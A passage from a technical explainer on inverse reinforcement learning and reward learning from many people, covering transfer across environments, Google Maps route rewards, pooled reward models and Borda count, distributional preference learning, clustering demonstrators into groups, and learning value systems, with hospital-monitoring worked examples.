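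The team tested the method on small random problems with 20 states and ten training environments, some similar to each other and some not. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. This loss averaged 0.13 when the program chose from the start which environment to watch the demonstrator in, and 0.20 when it took the environments in turn. Learning a reward in only one environment gave a loss of 0.24, while copying the demonstrator's policy from one environment gave 0.20, so the learned reward transferred worse than the copied policy. The usual argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy, evidently depends on training in sufficiently varied environments.

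An environment can be informative even if nobody can succeed in it. In another test, with 100 random mazes, the program often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the squares within reach were all worth the same. When the program chose the mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

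The demonstrators in these tests were programs that followed the exponential formula exactly, with a β that the observer knew. Villin and colleagues show that if the assumed β is wrong, or the demonstrator is suboptimal in some other way, the bound grows in proportion to the shortfall. An observer may also have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors in those estimates can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore add to their test a safety margin that grows with the estimation error.

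All of these guarantees assume that the demonstrators share one reward. Suppose Ana gets a reward of 1 for using door a and nothing for door b, and Ben the reverse. The observer sees Ana only in the first building, where she prefers door a, and Ben only in the second, where he prefers door b. In each building the preferred door leads to room X, so a single reward fits both people's behavior perfectly: the doors are worth the same, and each step in Y earns 1/9 less reward than a step in X. The observer would wrongly conclude that Ana and Ben both want to be in room X. In a third building where both doors lead to X, the doors would be equally good under this reward, although Ana and Ben would each have a clear preference. To discover the mistake, the observer would have to watch at least one of them in both of the first two buildings.

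### Route planning at world scale

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, every trip involves some transfer because each destination turns the road network into a slightly different decision problem. A policy learned for one destination is no use for another, but a reward for each road segment carries over. The program therefore scores every segment once, stores the scores and uses a fast search to find the best route for any start and destination.

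The full reward function has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which belong to individual road segments. In nine test cities, the hand-tuned baseline exactly predicted 42.7 per cent of car trips. A neural network that scored roads by general properties, such as surface and speed limit, reached 46.3 per cent. Adding a parameter for each segment raised this to 50.3 per cent, so more than half of the total improvement came from parameters that cannot be transferred to another city. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the full model was right 24.1 per cent more often than the baseline, but data for these vehicles were not available worldwide.

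Some of the segment parameters don't describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program fitted this behavior by giving that segment a large positive reward. The resulting routes were correct, but the reward was compensating for the map error. If someone corrected the map and kept the learned reward, the road's total reward would be too high. The two-doors example has the same problem, caused there by a potential instead of a map error.

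The regional reward functions all start from the same hand-tuned baseline, but nothing the program learns about drivers in Cairo affects its rewards for Manila. The team notes that common parameters could allow regions to share what is learned, but expects little benefit because trips are plentiful and accuracy is much the same in small and large regions.

### A shared prior and a few demonstrations

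A hospital may have only a few nights of data on each patient, so it has more to gain from sharing information between patients. Multi-task IRL fits the rewards of several related tasks together, assuming the rewards come from a common distribution. Meta-IRL uses earlier tasks to learn that distribution, or a good starting point for the fitting, so that a new task needs only a few demonstrations. The distribution serves as a prior, an estimate of the reward before any data from the new task arrive. The Google Maps team suggests a similar hierarchical model for adapting its rewards to individual travellers.

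Suppose the assistant has learned from earlier patients that nine in ten have Ana's weights and one in ten has Ben's. A new patient arrives, and the courses of action provide the same safety and privacy as before. If the patient chooses an empty room on the first night, that one demonstration raises the probability that they have Ben's weights from 10 to 98 per cent. Patients like Ana make that choice on only 0.2 per cent of nights, and patients like Ben on 87.9 per cent. If the patient chooses the compromise instead, the probability stays at 10 per cent, because both kinds of patient choose it equally often.

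When the new evidence is weak, the prior therefore determines what the assistant infers, and it favours the majority's values. Until a patient like Ben makes a choice that reveals his values, an assistant that acts on the most probable weights will treat him like Ana. A patient whose weights have a prior probability of zero is worse off, because the assistant will never consider those weights, whatever the patient does. How many demonstrations the prior saves also depends on how closely the new task resembles the old ones. A prior learned on quiet nights could make the assistant learn more slowly during visiting hours if patients' priorities are different then, because it would need extra evidence to override the prior.

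### From an onion to a donation

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of altruism, tries to carry a learned reward further, from one game to a quite different one. The participants were 300 people in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen. One chef has a much longer walk to the onions. The other can help by leaving an onion on a counter between them, but this takes time and so loses points. The participants believed their partner was another person, but it was a program.

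In the first round, the participants had the easier half. Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. The researchers used maximum entropy IRL with a small neural network to learn a reward function for each group from this round. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in one's own pot, but the Latino group's function assigned more value to the other chef having an onion.

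The team then tested the learned rewards in six altered kitchens, where helping took more or less effort. In all six, the reward learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more strongly than the one learned from White participants. This is transfer in the sense of the theorems above, with the same game and features but a different layout.

The second test used money instead of onions. A program received an irregular salary, paid unpredictable expenses and decided at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers kept the learned values but replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". Having the resource oneself was worth 1 in both versions, while the other agent having it was worth 0.27 in the Latino version and 0.08 in the White version. The Latino version donated more often, and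 both versions tended to give more when they were well off and the other agent had run out.

That result is not very impressive, because the researchers matched the features by hand, which was the hardest part of the transfer. A program that earns 0.27 instead of 0.08 when the other agent has money would be expected to donate more. Nobody in the study played the donation game, so the study doesn't show that the two groups would differ in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues say that the program's behavior needs to be compared with people's, and that a mismatch would mean the program is culturally misaligned. They cite an experiment in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

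The learned values may not have been stable even within the original kitchen. In the second round, the participants had the harder half, and half of them, chosen at random, received help from the program. Those who received help were significantly more generous in the third round than in the first. The difference between the two cultural groups was statistically significant only in the first round, which supplied the training data. The researchers also found that gender influenced sharing, and 78 per cent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino participants.

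Finally, a group's average is a poor predictor of how its individual members behave. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in altruistic behaviour. The standard deviation among Latino participants was 0.28 onions per soup, nearly three times the difference between the two groups' averages. A program that assigned people a reward based on their group would therefore misjudge many of them even in the original cooking task.

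## Pooling conflicting demonstrations into one reward

Oliveira and colleagues fitted one reward to each cultural group, and the Google Maps model uses one reward for all drivers in a region. Both methods treat many people's choices as if a single person had made them. The pooled reward can come close to what everyone wants if people differ only slightly, but it can describe preferences that nobody has if they disagree as Ana and Ben do.

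### Averaging feature counts

Suppose N people each supply one trajectory, and a program fits a maximum entropy model with a single set of weights w to all of them. It looks for the weights that make the whole collection most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

L(w) = w·f(ζ₁) + … + w·f(ζ_N) − N ln Z(w)

The derivative of ln Z is the vector of feature counts that the model predicts, so L is highest when

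predicted feature counts = [f(ζ₁) + … + f(ζ_N)] / N

The pooled model thus reproduces the average of everyone's feature counts. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) derives this equation and shows that a demonstrator can exploit the average by exaggerating. People who supply more data also have more influence. If the program treats each night as a trajectory, a patient who stays for thirty nights counts ten times as much as one who stays for three.

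In the hospital example, pooling can produce a badly wrong reward. The figures here are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published result. Suppose Ana always chooses close watching, with counts of (10, 0) for safety and privacy, and Ben always chooses an empty room, with (0, 10). With equal numbers of nights from each, the average is (5, 5). The data are symmetric in safety and privacy, so the two fitted weights are equal. If the model gives the compromise a probability of q, it predicts 10 × (1 − q)/2 + 6q = 5 + q units of each value, which matches the average only if q is zero. The compromise provides 12 units in total and the other courses provide 10, so q approaches zero only as both weights go to minus infinity. Because nobody chose the course with the most safety and privacy combined, the fitted reward implies that people dislike both.

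Now add a do-nothing option that provides neither value, such as leaving on a camera that nobody checks. Ana and Ben choose as before. With a common weight of w, the condition for a match becomes

(10e^(10w) + 6e^(12w)) / (2e^(10w) + e^(12w) + 1) = 5

This simplifies to e^(12w) = 5, so w = ln 5 / 12, or about 0.134. The compromise now has the highest reward and, under the model, a 37 per cent chance of being chosen, although neither patient ever chooses it. The same two people produce opposite pooled rewards because one domain contains an option that both reject.

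The reversal also occurs when choices are imperfect. If Ana and Ben make errors at the rates assumed earlier, the common weight is about −0.65 without the do-nothing option and 0.16 with it. An assistant that learned the weight of −0.65 on one ward and used it on another where doing nothing was possible would do nothing, which both patients rank last.

Even a program that matches the average counts may serve people poorly. If it chose close watching on half the nights and an empty room on the other half, its average counts would be (5, 5) and each patient would get an average score of 5. The compromise gives each of them 6.

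### Teachers who nearly agree

Pooling works better when the differences between people are small deviations from something they share. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each teacher i has the weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is a common set of weights and ηᵢ is random noise, drawn independently for each teacher from the same distribution. Each teacher behaves optimally for their own weights, and the program tries to do well under w*.

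Their benchmark is the uniform mixture, a policy that picks one teacher at random and behaves as that teacher would. They prove that with enough teachers and long enough trajectories, any policy that closely matches the average feature counts earns almost the same reward under w* as the uniform mixture. Maximum entropy IRL produces such a policy. The number of teachers that guarantees this can be large. With two features scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 53,000 teachers for an error below 1, when the total reward can reach about 14. They point out that an earlier project on ethical dilemmas had data from 1.3 million people.

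Another theorem bounds how far the uniform mixture can fall short of the best policy for w*. The bound grows with the size of the noise and the number of features. It doesn't shrink to zero as more teachers are added, because many of the new teachers also act on distorted weights. If Ana's and Ben's weights were both noisy versions of a patient's weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the uniform mixture would score 5 for that patient, while the compromise would score 6.

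Noothigattu and colleagues expected that a better algorithm could always close this gap and spent "significant effort" trying to prove it, but they proved the opposite. Their construction starts with a balanced option and two lopsided ones, much like the hospital's three courses. They choose the features so that each option is best for exactly a third of the teachers, even though the balanced one is best under w*. Adding two more features gives two versions of w* with different best options but the same pattern of choices. No amount of data can distinguish the two versions, so in the worst case no algorithm beats the uniform mixture.

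The team can do better in easier cases. For a single choice between several options, it searches for common weights that would produce the observed spread of choices, assuming normally distributed noise. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method found the balanced option every time in settings where a lopsided option was the most popular. A good model of how people differ can therefore recover a compromise that few of them choose.

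But the theorems only concern reward under w*. Any group of people has average weights, and their deviations from the average may look just like noise. This doesn't settle whether the average should guide decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues defend their assumption with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared moral judgement to grammar. Speakers share the rules of grammar but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. On this view, Ana's extra concern for safety would be a similar mistake, which is hard to accept if she has thought about it and would say the same tomorrow. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves warn that the pooled policy may not be coherent if rewards diverge widely, and that learning from the teachers may lead to undesirable behaviour if their values don't centre on a reasonable moral system.

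### Reward models and Borda count

Pooled rewards are most widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models with a reward model. Developers typically fit a single reward model to comparisons from many annotators. The usual formula assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains in a review of the statistics. But annotators may differ in expertise, attention and values.

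Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show what the reward model learns when this assumption is false. "Hidden context" is their term for anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the model, including who the annotator is. They prove that the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. For a reward model, an option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another option.

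The proof resembles the argument about feature counts. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its observed number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An option that wins more comparisons overall must therefore have a higher score. The theorem assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often.

Borda count can rank options differently from average utility, the average of everyone's scores. The team's example has three options, which could be monitoring plans for a ward of ten patients. Each patient always prefers the plan they score higher.

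| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from six patients | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from three patients | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from one patient | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average score | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Plan A has by far the highest average score, and six of the ten patients prefer it to plan B. Yet the reward model ranks plan B first, because B beats C more often than A does. Without plan C, A would come first. As with the do-nothing option, the order of two options depends on which other options are available.

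The opposite problem arises when a large group has a mild preference and a small group has a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises US students on college applications. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms the poorer students.

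In some cases the reward model does rank options by average utility. It does so, for example, when individual scores deviate from the average in the same random way for every option, which is similar to the assumption about like-minded teachers. Otherwise, comparisons may not contain enough information to tell which option has the higher average utility. Suppose two patients compare a plan with an alternative worth 0 to both. The plan is better on average if it is worth 3 to one patient and −1 to the other, but worse if it is worth 1 and −3. In both cases one patient prefers the plan and the other doesn't, so the data are identical.

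Errors can help here, because people make fewer of them when they care more. If Ana and Ben answered comparisons without error, each course would win half of its comparisons, and the reward model would rate all three equally. If they answer according to the exponential formula, the compromise beats close watching about 55 per cent of the time, because Ben prefers the compromise by 4 points and almost always chooses it, while Ana prefers close watching by only 2 points and sometimes chooses the compromise. The reward model then ranks the compromise first, whereas the model fitted to their demonstrations on the same ward ranked it last.

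This extra information has limits. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yan​g (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user's answers follow the exponential formula with that user's own scores, and describe the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical user". They measure a method's distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst case. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and each user answers one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

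(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, a user would prefer an option worth 1 to an option worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time. Even so, no method could guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best possible average satisfaction, however many users took part. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as that of the best possible method. It can worsen exponentially with β when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they normally do. These worst cases may be rare, but they concern only average satisfaction, which is a weaker demand than fairness to each group.

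### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a remedy, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution over possible scores instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts these distributions so that a score drawn for the preferred response tends to exceed a score drawn for the other. A wide distribution suggests that people judge the response differently, and more data will not necessarily narrow it.

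They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators were asked to choose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The type of prompt usually revealed which instruction applied, so the team had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher in pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

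| Training data and scoring | Prefers harmful answer | Matches human choice of more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, ten-score distribution, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten-score distribution, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The safety improvement came from judging each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, not from the distribution itself. This penalises answers that look good under one instruction and terrible under the other. With the mean-and-variance version, the same change reduced the rate from 30.5 to 20.3 per cent. That version also detected the conflict, as the responses themselves accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores when the team mixed the two kinds of data, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness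 alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone.

The conflict in this experiment was between two instructions, and the team tested reward models without training a chatbot. If the conflict were between people, judging options by the low end of the distribution would give great weight to whoever likes an option least. If the model recovered the ten patients' true scores, it would choose plan C, whose lowest score is 2, although nine of the ten prefer plan B. This method may be sensible for avoiding dangerous answers, but it is a poor way to choose a monitoring plan.

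### Disagreement in real data

A wide spread of scores could also mean that annotators are answering carelessly or have no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated similar material more than once. In the PluriHarms dataset, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When one person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In another dataset, PRISM, someone rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

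These inconsistencies can shift the pooled result. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. However, someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may partly explain why the less consistent annotators gave lower ratings. Removing them could therefore also remove a more permissive view that some of them sincerely hold. The team found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, and left open whether filtering produces better reward models.

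Other researchers put more emphasis on preserving disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats it as a possible sign of ambiguity or different but valid values, and cites earlier evidence that majority voting on labels can under-represent some social groups. People can disagree even about a very simple case. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked 21 people at one university whether a simulated farmer picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. Their answers differed widely, even though the researchers had explained the simulation's rules beforehand so that differences would reflect opinions and not misunderstandings.

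Conflicting labels can also teach a reward model something irrelevant. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. The opposing judgements of content probably cancelled out, leaving format as one of the few things that still predicted the labels. The paper's method avoids this by specifying the relevant preference for each pair in advance. This gives the model a clearer standard, but people who hold a different one may have no influence on the model.

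*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the opinions that reward models favour with those of different social groups. How closely a group matches depends on the model, but the groups rank in a similar order across models. People with incomes below $30,000 matched better than certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Low income therefore doesn't always mean a poor match, though the Pell Grant example might suggest it does. However, a model that matches a group's opinions may still not meet its needs. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language, notes that little public information exists about who annotates most reward datasets. Without it, researchers often cannot tell whether a poorly matched group was in the minority among the annotators or absent.

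## Separating people, the meanings of values and their weights

A pooled reward gives no sign that Ana and Ben disagree. Several methods preserve the disagreement by grouping the data by what people seem to want and fitting a separate reward to each group. Others also separate what a value means from how much each person cares about it.

### Sorting behaviour into groups

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, start with trajectories that carry no labels. One of their examples is a train station, where travellers buy tickets and go to their trains while other people wait to pick someone up. An observer sees what everyone does but not which purpose they have. The method assumes that there are K purposes, each with its own reward weights, and looks for them with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some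 information is missing:

1. The program gives each group random reward weights and a random share of the population.
2. For each trajectory, it calculates how probable that behaviour would be under each group's weights and multiplies the result by the group's share. It then rescales these numbers so that they add up to one. They are now the probabilities that the trajectory belongs to each group.
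3. It sets each group's share to the average of these probabilities. It also refits each group's weights by IRL, counting every trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging there.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Many IRL methods can do the fitting in step 3. The team's own method applies the exponential formula to single actions instead of whole trajectories. In a test with one demonstrator on a 16 × 16 grid, it earned more reward than six other methods once it had 30 trajectories. Maximum entropy IRL did worse, and the team suspects that it needs longer trajectories.

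Suppose that in the hospital the program starts by guessing there are two equally common groups of patients, one with a safety weight of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. A patient who chooses close watching on one night then has an 88 per cent probability of belonging to the first group, and after three such nights the probability is above 99 per cent. With long enough records from both patients, the program puts Ana in one group and Ben in the other, and the refitted weights approach 0.8 and 0.2 for her and 0.2 and 0.8 for him. The negative weights that came from pooling their data disappear.

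This works only if the program keeps each patient's nights together. If it treats every night as a separate trajectory, its only information is how often each of the three courses occurs, and many different pairs of groups could produce the same totals. But keeping the nights together assumes that a patient wants the same thing every night. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues point out that a driver may drive carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. For that driver, sorting trips instead of people makes sense, provided each trip contains enough choices to reveal its purpose.

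When a new person arrives, the program calculates the probability of each group from what the person has done so far and averages the groups' rewards accordingly:

merged reward = P(group 1) × reward 1 + … + P(group K) × reward K

The policy that is best for this merged reward has the highest expected reward for the new person. If a new patient is equally likely to resemble Ana or Ben, the merged weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the assistant chooses the compromise. It switches to close watching once it is more than two-thirds sure that the patient resembles Ana. Averaging here reflects uncertainty about one patient, so it is easier to defend than averaging the known wishes of two patients. The choice still depends on the scale assumed for each reward. If Ben's weights were three times as large, the assistant would choose an empty room at even odds.

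### How many groups there are

Someone has to choose K, and a wrong choice can merge people who disagree or split people who agree. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) avoids fixing the number of groups by using a Dirichlet process mixture. Under this prior, a new trajectory joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with a probability proportional to a constant. If the constant is 1 and all nine earlier patients are in one group, the tenth has a one in ten chance of starting another before any of their choices are observed. The program therefore never completely rules out new values, as it would with a prior limited to Ana's and Ben's weights. Someone still has to choose the constant, and a larger one tends to produce more groups.

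A model can also relate people to one another without sorting them into distinct groups. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses structured priors to express how similar the designer expects different experts or tasks to be. The same mathematics applies whether several experts have different aims in one task or one expert performs a series of tasks.

At the far end of this range, each person has their own reward model. Blair, Larson and Law, whose participants disagreed about the apple orchards, use a language model to talk each person through examples of behaviour. A language model then uses the record of that conversation to judge new behaviour on the person's behalf. Nobody ends up in the wrong group, and people can work out what they think as they talk. However, each person has to provide enough evidence for their own model, and a decision that affects several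 people still requires combining their models in some way.

### Rules that everyone follows

Ana and Ben may behave alike in some respects because they both have to obey the hospital's rules. A program that ignores the rules may explain this behaviour as a preference. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the two. Their method, MOCI, looks for a set C of forbidden states that applies to everyone, together with separate reward weights for each of K groups. For a member of group k, the probability of a trajectory is

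P(ζ) = e^(wₖ·f(ζ)) / Z(C, wₖ) if ζ avoids every state in C, and 0 otherwise

Here Z sums the exponentials of the permitted trajectories only. The program sorts and refits trajectories by EM as before. In each round it also searches the states that no demonstrator visited and forbids the one whose exclusion would make the observed behaviour most probable. It repeats this search until the improvement falls below a threshold.

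Forbidding a state makes the observed behaviour more probable because it removes alternatives people could have chosen. Suppose the hospital owns a better sensor that would provide 9 units each of safety and privacy. Ana and Ben would both score it at 9, and with their true weights the model predicts each would choose it on about 70 per cent of nights. If neither ever does, something is probably stopping them. Forbidding the sensor would raise the average log-probability of a night's choice by 1.22. A do-nothing option that provides neither value also goes unused, but forbidding it would raise the average by only 0.0003, because their preferences already explain why they avoid it.

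Ruling out an unvisited state can never make the observed behaviour less probable, so the threshold largely determines how many prohibitions the program finds. Shah and colleagues cite a workable range from 0.01 to 2, which would include the sensor at one end and exclude it at the other.

The MOCI experiments used small grids with grass, rocks and impassable water. Ten trajectories came from a simulated traveller who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and the program received all twenty without labels. It learned the right main preference for each traveller and identified the water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither traveller had happened to visit. On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator.

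Separating the travellers seems to have contributed little to this improvement. In another test on 50 datasets, MOCI had an error of 0.0267 when it treated all the demonstrations as one group and 0.0233 when it used two, but the results varied between datasets by more than this difference. Using two groups fit the trajectories slightly better, but MOCI found the shared prohibitions almost as well with one.

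Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as an application. Patients share limits on toxicity and eligibility, but some want to live as long as possible and others put quality of life first. MOCI would need changes for this, since it handles only absolute prohibitions and a designer has to choose K.

### What a value means and how much it matters

Clustering by reward does not distinguish a disagreement about priorities from a disagreement about meanings. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own reward function. The result is a reward vector with one component for safety, another for privacy and so on. Adding up a component over a trajectory shows how well that course of behaviour serves the value, and together these totals make up the grounding. A person's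 weights then turn the vector into a single reward:

R_person(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

The formula resembles the weighted sum of features used so far, but here the program has to learn the components as well as the weights. It learns them in two stages, using different data for each.

For the grounding, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and rate how much better one trajectory is, using a scale given by the exponential formula for comparisons. If close watching were 1 unit safer than a sensor, the rating would be 0.73. This number measures how much safer close watching is, not the probability that someone prefers it.

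The program needs degrees because rankings don't contain enough information to combine values. In the hospital table, the compromise comes second on both safety and privacy. It would still come second if it provided 4 units of each instead of 6, but then no patient would rank it first, whatever their weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the program reproduces the experts' answers exactly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned scores equal the true ones up to a constant. If each component is a weighted sum of p known features, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough. Where experts cannot give exact degrees, the team suggests having people rate each trajectory on a scale and calculating the degrees from the ratings.

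In the second stage, the program keeps the grounding fixed and infers one person's weights from their behaviour. It uses a form of maximum entropy IRL that matches how often the person takes each action in each state.

One of the two simulated tests involves a firefighter in a burning high-rise building, with 1,200 possible states. The values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. A firefighter who evacuates people from an intense fire while knowing little about the building serves proximity but not professionalism. The other test uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and measures sustainability by fuel consumption, comfort by a penalty on faster roads, and efficiency by travel time. The learned groundings ranked pairs of trajectories correctly at least 98 per cent of the time for the firefighter and every time for the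 roads. The table gives some of the weights the program then recovered.

| Test and order of values | True weights | Recovered weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter: professionalism, proximity | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
| Firefighter | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.800, 0.201 | 99.4% |
| Roads: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
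| Roads | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Roads | 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |

These conditions are close to ideal, because the program fitted the weights to each simulated agent's exact policy. Real people would provide only a limited sample of their behaviour.

In the road network, the program matched the agents' behaviour perfectly but still got some of the weights wrong. Saving fuel and saving time usually go together in this network, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The driver in the third row gives sustainability no weight, but the program estimates a weight of 0.148.

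That error hardly matters in Shanghai but could matter a lot elsewhere. Suppose a route in another city saves 1 unit of time, uses 4 more units of fuel and is just as comfortable as the alternative. The driver would take it, but a navigation system using the recovered weights would reject it, because the gain from saving time (0.447) is smaller than the loss from using more fuel (0.592). To recover the driver's weights, the system would need to observe choices in places where saving time and saving fuel conflict.

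### A whole society at once

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many people. Its program learns one grounding for the whole society, groups people by their weights, and trains a policy for each group. It evaluates the result with three measures.

Coherence is the share of people's judgements about single values that the common grounding reproduces, averaged over people and values. If Ana and Ben both think that the sensor is more private than a camera, the grounding should reproduce that judgement.

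Representativeness is the share of people's overall preferences that their group's weights reproduce. The hospital's three courses give three pairs to compare, and Ana and Ben have opposite preferences on all three. Two groups, one with Ana's weights and one with Ben's, would reproduce all their preferences, for a representativeness of 1. A single group with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would reproduce only one of each patient's three preferences, for a representativeness of a third.

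Giving each person a separate group could make representativeness perfect, but the model would not summarise anything. The program therefore also measures conciseness, the smallest share of comparisons on which any two groups disagree. Conciseness is 1 for Ana's and Ben's groups. It would drop to 0 if the program added a group with a safety weight of 0.7, because that group would rank the three courses exactly as Ana does.

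The program first maximises coherence, so that disagreements about priorities don't distort the meanings of the values. Given that grounding, it looks for groups that minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

It begins with a fixed collection of comparisons and fits a grounding and groups to them. It then goes through the following loop:

1. The program acts in the simulated environment, using the current weights of a randomly chosen group, and stores what happens.
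2. At regular intervals, it shows pairs of these trajectories to a random selection of people. They indicate which trajectory better serves each value and which they prefer overall.
3. It moves each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their preferences, then updates the grounding and the weights.
4. It continues training a single policy network that takes a set of weights as an input, so the same network can act for any group.

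The loop matters because a policy in training may produce behaviour unlike anything in the original comparisons. An earlier version of the algorithm without the loop reproduced 91.5 per cent of the overall preferences in the firefighter test, but the policies trained on its rewards scored 0 on hypervolume, which measures how good a range of trade-offs the policies offer. With the loop, the groups' policies scored 38.8, close to the 40.5 of policies trained on the true rewards.

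The new firefighter test had 15 simulated agents, three for each of five sets of weights. In another test, 28 agents, two for each of 14 sets of weights, judged a car's driving by whether it reached its destination, respected pedestrians and avoided bumps. The main baseline was PbMORL, a 2024 method by Mu and colleagues that learns a reward vector from comparisons but does not sort people into groups, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added a sorting step to it.

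| Method | Firefighter: representativeness | Firefighter: groups found | Car: representativeness | Car: groups found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, no loop | 0.915 | 2 | 0.771 | 1 to 5 |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 2 to 4 | 0.890 | 5 to 9 |
| New algorithm | 0.968 | 4 or 5 | 0.908 | 4 to 6 |

The new algorithm also uses more realistic evidence than PbMORL. It needs only people's own preferences and their judgements about what the values mean, whereas PbMORL can involve judgements under any set of weights, including ones that nobody in the society holds.

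In the car test, the algorithm reduced 14 sets of weights to between four and six groups, so some agents shared a group with others whose priorities differed from theirs. The representativeness of 0.908 is an average over agents, so a minority could still be badly represented. The average would be the same if the model reproduced 95 per cent of the preferences of 26 agents and only 36 per cent for the other two. Fewer than half of the firefighter groups' policies were exactly Pareto-optimal (meaning that no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another), although most of the rest came close. Because each group has its own policy, a decision that binds everyone would still need an aggregation rule.

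### When people disagree about meanings

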